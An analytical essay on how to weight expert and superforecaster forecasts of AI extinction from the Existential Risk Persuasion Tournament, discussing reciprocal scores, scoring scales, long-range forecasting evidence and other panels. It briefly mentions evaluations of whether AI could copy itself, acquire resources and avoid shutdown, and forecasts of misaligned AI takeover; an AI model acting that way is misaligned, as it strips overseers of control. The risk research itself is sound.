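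Weighting superforecasters by their skill at predicting others hardly changes their median forecast for an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills a tenth of humanity. But the top scorers were much more doubtful than their peers that AI would kill almost everyone. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction, which is 18% for all superforecasters and 5% for the top scorers.

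### How much could be luck?

The formula for selecting a top group, used earlier with accuracy scores, can also be solved for the correlation between reciprocal scores and beliefs that would produce a given shift. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 falls by 1.47 log-odds units, and members of a top fifth score on average 1.40 SDs above the mean. If beliefs have an SD of 2.5 log-odds units, the implied correlation is −1.47/(1.40 × 2.5), or about −0.42. With an SD of 4, it is −0.26.

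Both figures are larger than any correlation between accuracy and risk forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute could easily have missed. If the correlation were −0.42 across all participants, continuous weights would lower the log-odds pool from 0.43% to 0.25% when the weights' standard deviation is half their mean, and to 0.15% when it equals their mean.

But the shift of 1.47 log-odds units is based on only 16 people. If the SD is 2.5, the median of 16 superforecasters picked at random would typically differ from the whole group's by about 0.7 units, so the shift is roughly two standard errors. If the SD is 4, the shift is only 1.3 standard errors. Hadshar also reports that, within each group, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. This is better evidence than the comparison with the top fifth because it uses everyone's scores, though Hadshar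 gives no coefficients.

The experts' figure is much weaker because it is the median of only five forecasts, which is just the third-highest. Suppose the five forecasts were 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.24%, 2% and 10% (all invented except 0.24%). If the expert at 0.24% had scored slightly worse and been replaced by someone at 5%, the median would have been 2%.

A confidence interval for the median is correspondingly wide. Five random people have a 6% chance (2 × 0.5⁵) of all falling on the same side of their population's median, so even an interval from the lowest of the five forecasts to the highest would contain the true median only 94% of the time. If the experts' log-odds are normally distributed with an SD of 2.5, the 95% interval around 0.24% runs from about 0.02% to 3.2%, which includes the median for all the AI experts.

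The implied correlation for the experts, −0.73, is also implausibly strong. If both the reciprocal scores and the extinction forecasts have a reliability of 0.8, the correlation without noise would have to be −0.91. Five experts picked at random would have a median forecast of 0.24% or lower about 3% of the time if the SD is 2.5, and about 12% of the time if it is 4. Luck may well have exaggerated the drop, though it probably doesn't explain all of it.

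### The case for skill

Hadshar thinks it's plausible that people with high reciprocal scores are more accurate overall, and argues that this would justify giving their forecasts more weight. Research on geopolitical questions supports the idea, since people whose forecasts are close to the crowd's tend to be accurate over the following months.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, XPT participants who were better at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources, not only AI. A chance result on a single AI question could not explain this broader pattern.

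People who understand others' views plausibly have better-founded views themselves. Someone who puts AI extinction at 20% and believes that superforecasters put it at 10% sees only a modest disagreement. If she knew that their median was 0.38%, she would have a strong reason to check her argument against theirs. She might still conclude that they were wrong, but her estimate would be better founded because she had checked it.

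The top-scoring superforecasters' median forecast was 0.088%, further from the experts' median than the 0.38% median for all superforecasters. So the top scorers weren't simply the people who agreed most with the crowd. If they had been, their median would have been close to 0.38%, or perhaps higher, because participants also had to predict the experts' forecasts.

The trouble with this case is that general forecasting skill should show up elsewhere too. Suppose that reciprocal scores and accuracy on the resolved questions both reflect one underlying skill, and that this skill is the only reason why good predictors of others worry less. We can then estimate how strongly accuracy should correlate with extinction forecasts:

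- Reciprocal scores would have a correlation of about 0.69 with skill. This is the underlying correlation of 0.77 from the Good Judgment Project data, multiplied by the square root of an assumed reliability of 0.8.
- Accuracy scores with a reliability of 0.3 would have a correlation of about 0.55 with skill.
- Skill would have a correlation of −0.42/0.69 = −0.61 with the log-odds of extinction.
- Accuracy would therefore have a correlation of −0.61 × 0.55 = −0.33 with the log-odds of extinction.

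The Forecasting Research Institute would almost certainly have detected a correlation of −0.33, but it found correlations close to zero for every long-run risk it examined. The conflict is milder if beliefs have a standard deviation of 4 and the accuracy scores have a reliability of only 0.16. The expected correlation is then −0.15, which the institute had about an even chance of missing. AI's fast progress may also have lowered some sceptics' scores on the resolved questions, hiding part of a relationship between accuracy and concern. Still, the near-zero correlations count against the idea that people who predict others well are less worried because they are better forecasters in general.

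Most of the evidence that reciprocal scores identify accurate people comes from short-run questions. A defender of the scores could argue that judgement about the distant future is a separate skill, which short-run questions don't measure. That may be true, but it would also make this evidence much less relevant to the forecast for 2100.

### Superforecasters predicting superforecasters

Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar therefore suggests that superforecasters may have done well because they belong to a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

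A little algebra shows what the tie does and doesn't tell us. Let s be the superforecasters' advantage in general skill at predicting others, h their extra advantage when the others are superforecasters, and k the experts' advantage when the others are experts. Then

superforecasters' lead in predicting superforecasters = s + h

superforecasters' lead in predicting experts = s − k

The second lead is about zero, so s roughly equals k. If experts had no special insight into each other's views, the superforecasters had no advantage in general skill, and their whole lead came from familiarity. Otherwise, the superforecasters must have had enough extra general skill to offset that insight.

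The experts probably had only a little insight into each other's views. They came from different fields, and many had presumably never met, though a large minority had been to effective altruism meetups, where they may have heard each other's views on AI. The separate teams in the tournament's second stage helped both groups in the same way. So the superforecasters may have been slightly better at predicting others.

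Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the resolved questions, and superforecasters were less accurate on the four AI questions. This record is consistent with superforecasters having a small advantage in accuracy.

Familiarity can explain the difference between groups more easily than the pattern within them. All the superforecasters belonged to the same community, yet the better predictors among them were less worried. Perhaps long-standing members both know the community's views better and share them more. The top five experts might also have already followed forecasting tournaments and picked up some of the superforecasters' scepticism. Researchers could investigate this by comparing participants' scores with how long they had been involved in forecasting, but neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

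### Projecting one's own view

People often assume that others think much as they do. Karger and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the XPT, where participants who were strongly worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The same participants gave especially extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. Karger and colleagues attribute this to people looking for evidence that confirms their beliefs, which they do more freely when they won't soon face embarrassment for being wrong. This would also help explain why short-run accuracy was unrelated to views on risk. If the most worried people made forecasts for 2024 that were similar to everyone else's, their scores would be similar too.

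A simple model shows what projection does to reciprocal scores. Let m be the group's true median, b a person's own forecast and λ the extent to which she leans towards her own view. Her guess about the group is

guess = (1 − λ) × m + λ × b

so her error is λ × |b − m|. If everyone has the same λ, ranking people by their errors is the same as ranking them by how far their own forecasts are from the group's median. Weighting people by their reciprocal scores would then just give more influence to those who already agreed with the group. Their agreement couldn't count as independent support for the group's view, because it was how they earned the extra weight.

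The worried participants may have overestimated others' worries because they were projecting, but poor judgement could also have made them misread both the danger from AI and other people's views. It would help to know whether strong sceptics made the opposite mistake. If they underestimated other people's forecasts by a similar factor, both sides were probably projecting. If they predicted others well, the case that the two groups differ in skill would be stronger.

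### Percentage points or logarithms?

Projection affects worried people and sceptics differently depending on how the tournament measures errors. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 0.38%. One participant's own forecast is 20%, another's is 0.001%, and each guesses that the superforecasters' median is 20% of the way from its true value to their own forecast.

In percentage points, the worried participant guesses 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.3%, an error of 3.9 points. The sceptic guesses 0.30%, an error of 0.08 points. The sceptic looks about 50 times as good at predicting others, though both project their own views onto them to the same degree.

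On a base-10 logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten, the worried participant's own forecast is 1.72 units above the median and the sceptic's is 2.58 units below it. If each predicts a value 20% of the way from the median to their own forecast on this scale, their errors are 0.34 and 0.52 units, so the sceptic now does worse.

This second calculation changes two things at once, the scale on which people lean and the scale on which the tournament scores them. Here are all four combinations:

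| Scale on which people lean | Scale of the score | Error of person at 20% | Error of person at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Percentage points | 3.9 | 0.08 |
| Percentage points | Log10 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Log10 | Percentage points | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Log10 | Log10 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The worried participant does worse in three of the four cases. A logarithmic score is fairer only if people also think about others' forecasts in ratios; if they think in percentage points, it still favours the sceptic.

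Even without projection, scoring errors in percentage points only lightly penalizes guesses that are far too low. The superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction was 0.38%, so someone who knows nothing about superforecasters and guesses zero is off by 0.38 points, while someone who carefully estimates 1% is off by 0.62. Forecasters who habitually give tiny numbers can therefore seem good at predicting others.

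These effects could explain a good part of the superforecasters' shift. Suppose people's guesses also contain random errors of a few tenths of a percentage point. These errors would hide the difference in accuracy between someone whose own forecast is 0.3% and someone whose forecast is 0.001%, because leaning towards their own views adds at most 0.08 points to their error. The top fifth would then be close to a random sample of everyone whose own forecast is below, say, 2%. If superforecasters' log-odds are normally distributed around 0.38% with an SD of 2.5, the median of that sample is 0.17%. With an SD of 4, it is 0.07%. The actual figure, 0.088%, is between the two.

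However, participants also had to predict the experts' median, which added to the errors of strong sceptics. If the true expert median is 3%, the person at 0.001% misses it by 0.60 percentage points, which brings her total error across both predictions to 0.68. Somebody whose own forecast is 3% makes no error about the experts and an error of 0.52 points about the superforecasters. The person at 20% has a total error of 7.3. With both predictions counted, scoring on the percentage scale still penalises very worried people heavily but no longer favours extreme sceptics over the moderately worried. If this scoring removed only those above 6%, for example, the median of the remaining superforecasters would be 0.25% with an SD of 2.5 and 0.11% with an SD of 4.

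Hadshar doesn't specify which scale the XPT used to score people's predictions of each other, and the earlier design papers don't settle the question. In 2021, Karger and colleagues suggested prizes that depended on squared distance, but their main example was a number of deaths, not a tiny probability. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, they recommended logarithmic rules because these are more sensitive to differences between low probabilities, but they were discussing how to score forecasts against outcomes.

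The scale matters a good deal for interpreting the 0.088%. If the XPT measured errors in percentage points, projection and a habit of giving tiny numbers could account for much of the superforecasters' shift, and possibly all of it if their beliefs are very spread out. If both the scores and people's leanings were logarithmic, projection would have favoured superforecasters with forecasts between 0.38% and 3%, so the top scorers' median should have been higher than the group's. Since it was lower, projection couldn't explain the shift, and skill or familiarity would become more likely explanations. For the experts, projection could explain some of the drop on either scale, because many of them started well above both medians.

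### A survey on digital minds

Another survey offers a partial check. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Its questions included when such systems might first exist and how quickly their numbers might grow. Participants also predicted how others in their own field would answer two of the questions, on when digital minds would arrive and how many members of the public would believe in them.

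Caviola and Saad gave each participant a score for these predictions and correlated it with about 50 other answers. Only four of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three on average, and four or more about a quarter of the time if the answers were independent. A common precaution with so many tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/50 = 0.001. None of the four correlations met that threshold.

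Three of the four significant results concerned the speed of growth. In all three, people who were better at predicting their peers expected digital minds to multiply faster. For example, they gave fewer years until digital minds would have a combined capacity for welfare equal to that of a trillion humans, with a correlation of −0.37. Caviola and Saad think this may be a real relationship, though they urge caution. The questions about speed differed only in the size of the population they specified, so the three results are hardly stronger evidence than one would be.

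The XPT and the digital minds survey together don't show a general link between predicting others well and expecting less dramatic change. In the XPT, good predictors thought catastrophe less likely. In the digital minds survey, good predictors had the same beliefs as everybody else on most questions and expected faster change on a few. Many respondents to the digital minds survey had connections to communities that take the subject seriously, whereas most participants who answered the XPT's AI questions were superforecasters with low estimates of AI risk.

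The score is noisy because it is based on only two questions, and the p-values suggest that only about 50 people had one, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Caviola and Saad also warn that some people may have scored well only because they guessed correctly who else was taking part. Hadshar raises a similar worry about superforecasters, but many of them already knew each other, while participants in the digital minds survey had to work out who the others were.

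### Separating skill from agreement

It would be useful to score XPT participants only on how well they predicted others' forecasts about subjects unrelated to catastrophe, such as global temperature or the share of electricity from wind and solar power, and then compare those scores with their own forecasts of AI extinction. Fear of AI can't directly distort a participant's guess about what others expect from solar power. If the people who predict others well on such subjects are still less worried about AI, simple projection doesn't explain why.

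The analyst would have to exclude every question about catastrophe or extinction, not just the AI questions. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, perhaps because some people see the world as more fragile than others do. A person who worries about AI probably also worries about pandemics and nuclear war, and may expect other people to share all these worries. The analyst would also need to run the comparison within each group, so that superforecasters' knowledge of each other didn't create a correlation by itself. With 88 superforecasters, she would almost certainly detect a correlation of −0.42 and have about a 70% chance of detecting one of −0.26.

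Ranking the superforecasters solely by how well they predicted the AI experts' median of 3% could be even more revealing. Projection would then favour those whose own forecasts were near 3%, so the top scorers should be more worried than their peers. General skill would favour the same people as before, who should be less worried. Familiarity with other superforecasters would give nobody an advantage.

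A third test would compare people whose own estimates are equally far from the superforecasters' median on a logarithmic scale but in opposite directions, such as those near 3.8% and those near 0.038%. If projection alone explains the errors, the two groups' errors should be equally large on that scale, with the worried group guessing too high and the sceptics too low. If the sceptics' errors are smaller, agreement with the crowd can't explain the difference, because both groups are equally far from the median.

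The code in the Forecasting Research Institute's public repository should show how the institute calculated the reciprocal scores. Outside researchers could run all three comparisons if the released forecasts include people's predictions of each other's forecasts, and the institute could run them in any case.

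## Should skill over three years count for a forecast to 2100?

Weighting by short-run accuracy and weighting by skill at predicting others' forecasts both assume that whatever made someone good at a task with quick results also helps them judge an unprecedented event up to 78 years away. The XPT can't test this assumption before 2100, but it's easy to work out how much depends on it.

Let t be the correlation between people's forecasting skill over three years and their skill over 78. If accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3, as assumed earlier, someone who scores k SDs above average has an expected long-range skill of

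√0.3 × t × k

The top quarter score 1.27 SDs above average. If t is 1, that puts them at about the 76th percentile of long-range skill on average. If t is 0.5, they are at the 64th percentile, and if it is 0.2, the 56th. If t is zero, weighting by accuracy adds only noise. Weighting by reciprocal scores would do more damage if those scores had no bearing on long-range skill, because it would still lower the estimate of AI extinction several-fold without justification.

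### What might carry over

Some forecasting habits should help on any horizon. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's researchers as saying that their best forecasters were more intelligent, more politically knowledgeable and more open-minded than the rest, and spent more time deliberating and updating. Apart from political knowledge, these traits aren't tied to a subject or a deadline. Good forecasters also tend to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and to be calibrated, so that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

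Long-range questions also require some arithmetic that people often get wrong. If a risk is f per year and the years are independent, the risk over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant annual risk of 1% compounds to 63% over a century. Adding up the annual risks gives 100%, while forgetting to adjust for the longer period leaves the estimate at 1%. The second mistake understates the risk 63-fold, which is far larger than the eightfold gap between the superforecasters' and AI experts' median forecasts of extinction.

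On the other hand, superforecasters built their records on questions that resolved within weeks or months, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had feedback on a series of 78-year forecasts. The evidence is also different, since people can use current prices and inventories to forecast next month's oil price, but forecasting AI extinction requires weighing arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

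A short-run record is also weak evidence of how well someone forecasts very small probabilities. Morris, describing the Forecasting Research Institute's plans for a second tournament, notes that people usually treat such probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about them. Among 100 independent events, the chance that none happens is 5% if each has a 3% chance and 68% if each has a 0.38% chance. An analyst would therefore need something like 100 such events to tell whether a forecaster's "3%" should have been "0.38%", and the XPT has only 38 resolved questions of all kinds.

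### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Direct evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed past exercises in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* and concluded that we can learn little from them, because many of the forecasts were too vague to check and few came with probabilities. One of his examples is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but without a stated probability we can't tell whether the forecaster was well calibrated or lucky.

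The best study so far is by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 panel also forecast border changes and secessions. By 2022 all these questions had answers, so the researchers could compare specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

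| Subject | Horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders and secession | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders and secession | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

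The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups beat it at 25 years, so long-range forecasting isn't hopeless. On proliferation, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did become declared nuclear powers within 25 years, while the generalists gave them 52%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities to the countries that didn't.

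The results offer some support for weighting by short-run accuracy, because the group that was ahead at five years was still ahead at 25, and the groups that were level stayed level. But the horizons overlap, so a country that tested a bomb in the first year counted towards the 25-year score too, and the latest event in the proliferation data, North Korea's test in 2006, came 18 years after the first panel's forecasts. The specialists' advantage also seems to have come from knowing about proliferation, since specialists in border disputes had no advantage on their own subject. That supports weighting XPT participants by their knowledge of AI more than it supports weighting them by accuracy across topics as varied as hydrogen and bioweapons.

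The study provides less evidence about rare events. Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes with a base rate of 5% to 25% over 25 years, and they concede that they posed easy questions in a calm period of history. Participants also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would both have rounded to zero.

The 1997 panel did answer one question that resembles AI extinction more closely, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

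| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two horizons. But giving them more weight would hardly change the forecast for 2097, because the two groups' forecasts for that year agree. The 100-year forecasts were instead related to people's views of nuclear deterrence, with an absolute correlation of 0.77. Those who thought deterrence was fragile expected war much more often.

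The specialists' good record on nuclear war also depended on there being no war. If one had broken out in the first ten years, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Anyone who gives low probabilities to catastrophes will look like the better forecaster until one happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalises people much more heavily for dismissing something that then occurs, but it doesn't help identify the better forecasters before a catastrophe happens.

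### Other panels with good short-run records

If short-run accuracy led people towards the right answer about AI, different panels of accurate forecasters should give similar answers. The usual counterexample is Samotsvety, a small group whose members mostly had very strong records on public forecasting platforms. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety (2022) published forecasts from 11 members. After dropping the highest and lowest forecasts and averaging the log-odds of the rest, the group put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe happened before AI was capable of a takeover. The individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

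A takeover could leave many people alive, so the 25% figure isn't directly comparable to the XPT's extinction forecasts. But the difference in wording probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if only one takeover in ten led to extinction, a 25% chance of takeover would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction, more than six times the superforecasters' median.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, also asked superforecasters about AI. They reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. *Existential catastrophe* includes extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' final median was 1%.

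Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 superforecasters in its spreadsheet as AI experts. The median of their initial forecasts was about 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the eight others who gave a single number. In this small panel, the superforecasters who knew more about AI were no more worried than the rest.

All these groups also answered a question that assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, which removes much of the disagreement about when it will arrive:

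| Panel | Outcome, given AGI by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, all 11 | AI existential catastrophe, no deadline | 38% |
| Samotsvety, subgroup of 5 | AI existential catastrophe, no deadline | 23% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 | 6% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2200 | 3% |
| XPT experts | Extinction by 2200 | 7% |

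The subgroup consists of members who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety. Their lower figures suggest that ties to the movement explain part of the gap. Samotsvety added some members through social connections and acknowledges that this tilted the group towards effective altruism. But the subgroup's 23% is nearly four times the Good Judgment figure. Exposure to the arguments can't easily explain the difference either, since most Samotsvety members had at least read Carlsmith's report, which the Good Judgment panel also reviewed.

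Forecasters with good short-run records can hold very different views on AI. Eleven people are too few to show that the XPT superforecasters are wrong, but they do show how much a group's forecast depends on which accurate forecasters an organiser recruits.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. He was unsure how far to defer to them on long-term questions, where their record is less proven, and their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. He also acknowledged that their advantage may lie in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to put into a written argument.

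### Why early questions may not separate the two sides

A short-run score can only favour one side of a dispute if the sides made different short-run forecasts, and on many XPT questions they didn't. As Morris points out, if worried and unworried people expect the same things by 2030, what happens by then won't show who is right about 2100.

A little algebra makes this precise. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at a and another puts it at b, and both give some early event a probability of c. If the event happens, they will move to a₁ and b₁, and if it doesn't, to a₀ and b₀. A consistent forecaster's current belief equals the average of her possible later beliefs, so

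c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀ = a

and the same holds for b. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

c × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) × (a₀ − b₀) = a − b

The forecasters expect to disagree as much after learning whether the event happened as they do now, so the event can bring them closer together only if its absence would push them further apart.

To find questions that would do better, the Forecasting Research Institute used its follow-up project, an eight-week *adversarial collaboration* between opponents in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 AI experts who were worried about existential catastrophe. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was still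 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

Participants searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

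The two sides also had different cruxes. The sceptics' best ones concerned lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. This limits what we can learn from the four AI outcomes that the experts predicted better than the superforecasters did, because similar results would not have changed most participants' minds much.

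Part of the dispute was about timing. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

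Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Short-run scores will usually favour the sceptics' assumption, even if it fails at some point this century.

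### Changing the weights or changing the forecasts

Weighting changes how much each person's forecast counts but doesn't update the forecast. XPT participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 38 outcomes used to set the weights provide later evidence about who forecasts well, but the forecasts still reflect what participants believed in 2022. If every superforecaster has since doubled her estimate, reweighting the 2022 answers won't show it.

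A better way to use new evidence is to ask the same people again. Morris describes a plan to have participants revise their long-run forecasts after seeing the short-run results. Until someone does this, the post-tournament survey that Hadshar reports is a rough substitute. When respondents were asked to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

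In the same survey, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. Their overall forecast should be an average of two cases:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI)

Putting in 0.225%, 13% and 1% gives about 0.11% for extinction without AGI by 2070. We can then change the probability of AGI and leave everything else alone:

| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Implied chance of extinction by 2100 |
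|---|---|
| 13% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| 90% | 0.91% |

This is only approximate, because one person's beliefs should obey the formula but a group's medians don't have to. Still, a superforecaster who moved from 13% to 90% would raise her extinction forecast about fourfold, while weighting by accuracy would probably multiply the pooled odds by less than 1.5.

A 13% chance now looks much too low. AI reached Olympiad gold earlier than the superforecasters expected, and by September 2026 it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But, as Todd notes, AI had not yet had the large effects on GDP or employment that the survey's definition of AGI implies.

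If AGI arrives well before 2070, even the superforecasters' conditional forecast of 1% by 2100 may be too low. Their forecast rises to 3% by 2200, so they evidently thought the danger would last long after AGI arrived. Arrival in 2035 would leave 65 years for something to go wrong before 2100, compared with 30 years for arrival in 2070.

New evidence can also lower forecasts. Six of the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration reduced their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. A full update would therefore account for how safely recent systems behave and how well governments respond, as well as a fourfold increase from faster timelines.

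### What the 2030 questions can test

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 2030 questions relevant to AI include when the first advanced AI appears, how much the US computer industry spends on research, how many people in rich countries are in the labour force, and what share of US GDP comes from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, clean energy, public health emergencies and nuclear weapons.

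With these outcomes, the institute can check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. A strong correlation would be the first direct evidence from the XPT that skill persists over longer horizons, while a correlation near zero would seriously weaken the case for any weighting by short-run accuracy. Several of the 2030 questions extend earlier ones, so a single mistake about hydrogen costs could count in both 2024 and 2030. It would therefore be more convincing to compare accuracy across subjects, such as accuracy on climate questions for 2024 with accuracy on AI questions for 2030.

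The 2030 results can also show whether people who are good at eight-year forecasts hold unusual views about extinction. But the absence of a disaster will provide almost no evidence about whose extinction forecasts are better. The superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001% and the AI experts put it at 0.02%, so humanity's survival will favour the superforecasters by only 1.0002 to 1. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance and the experts 5%, so reaching 2050 without one would favour the superforecasters by only 1.04 to 1.
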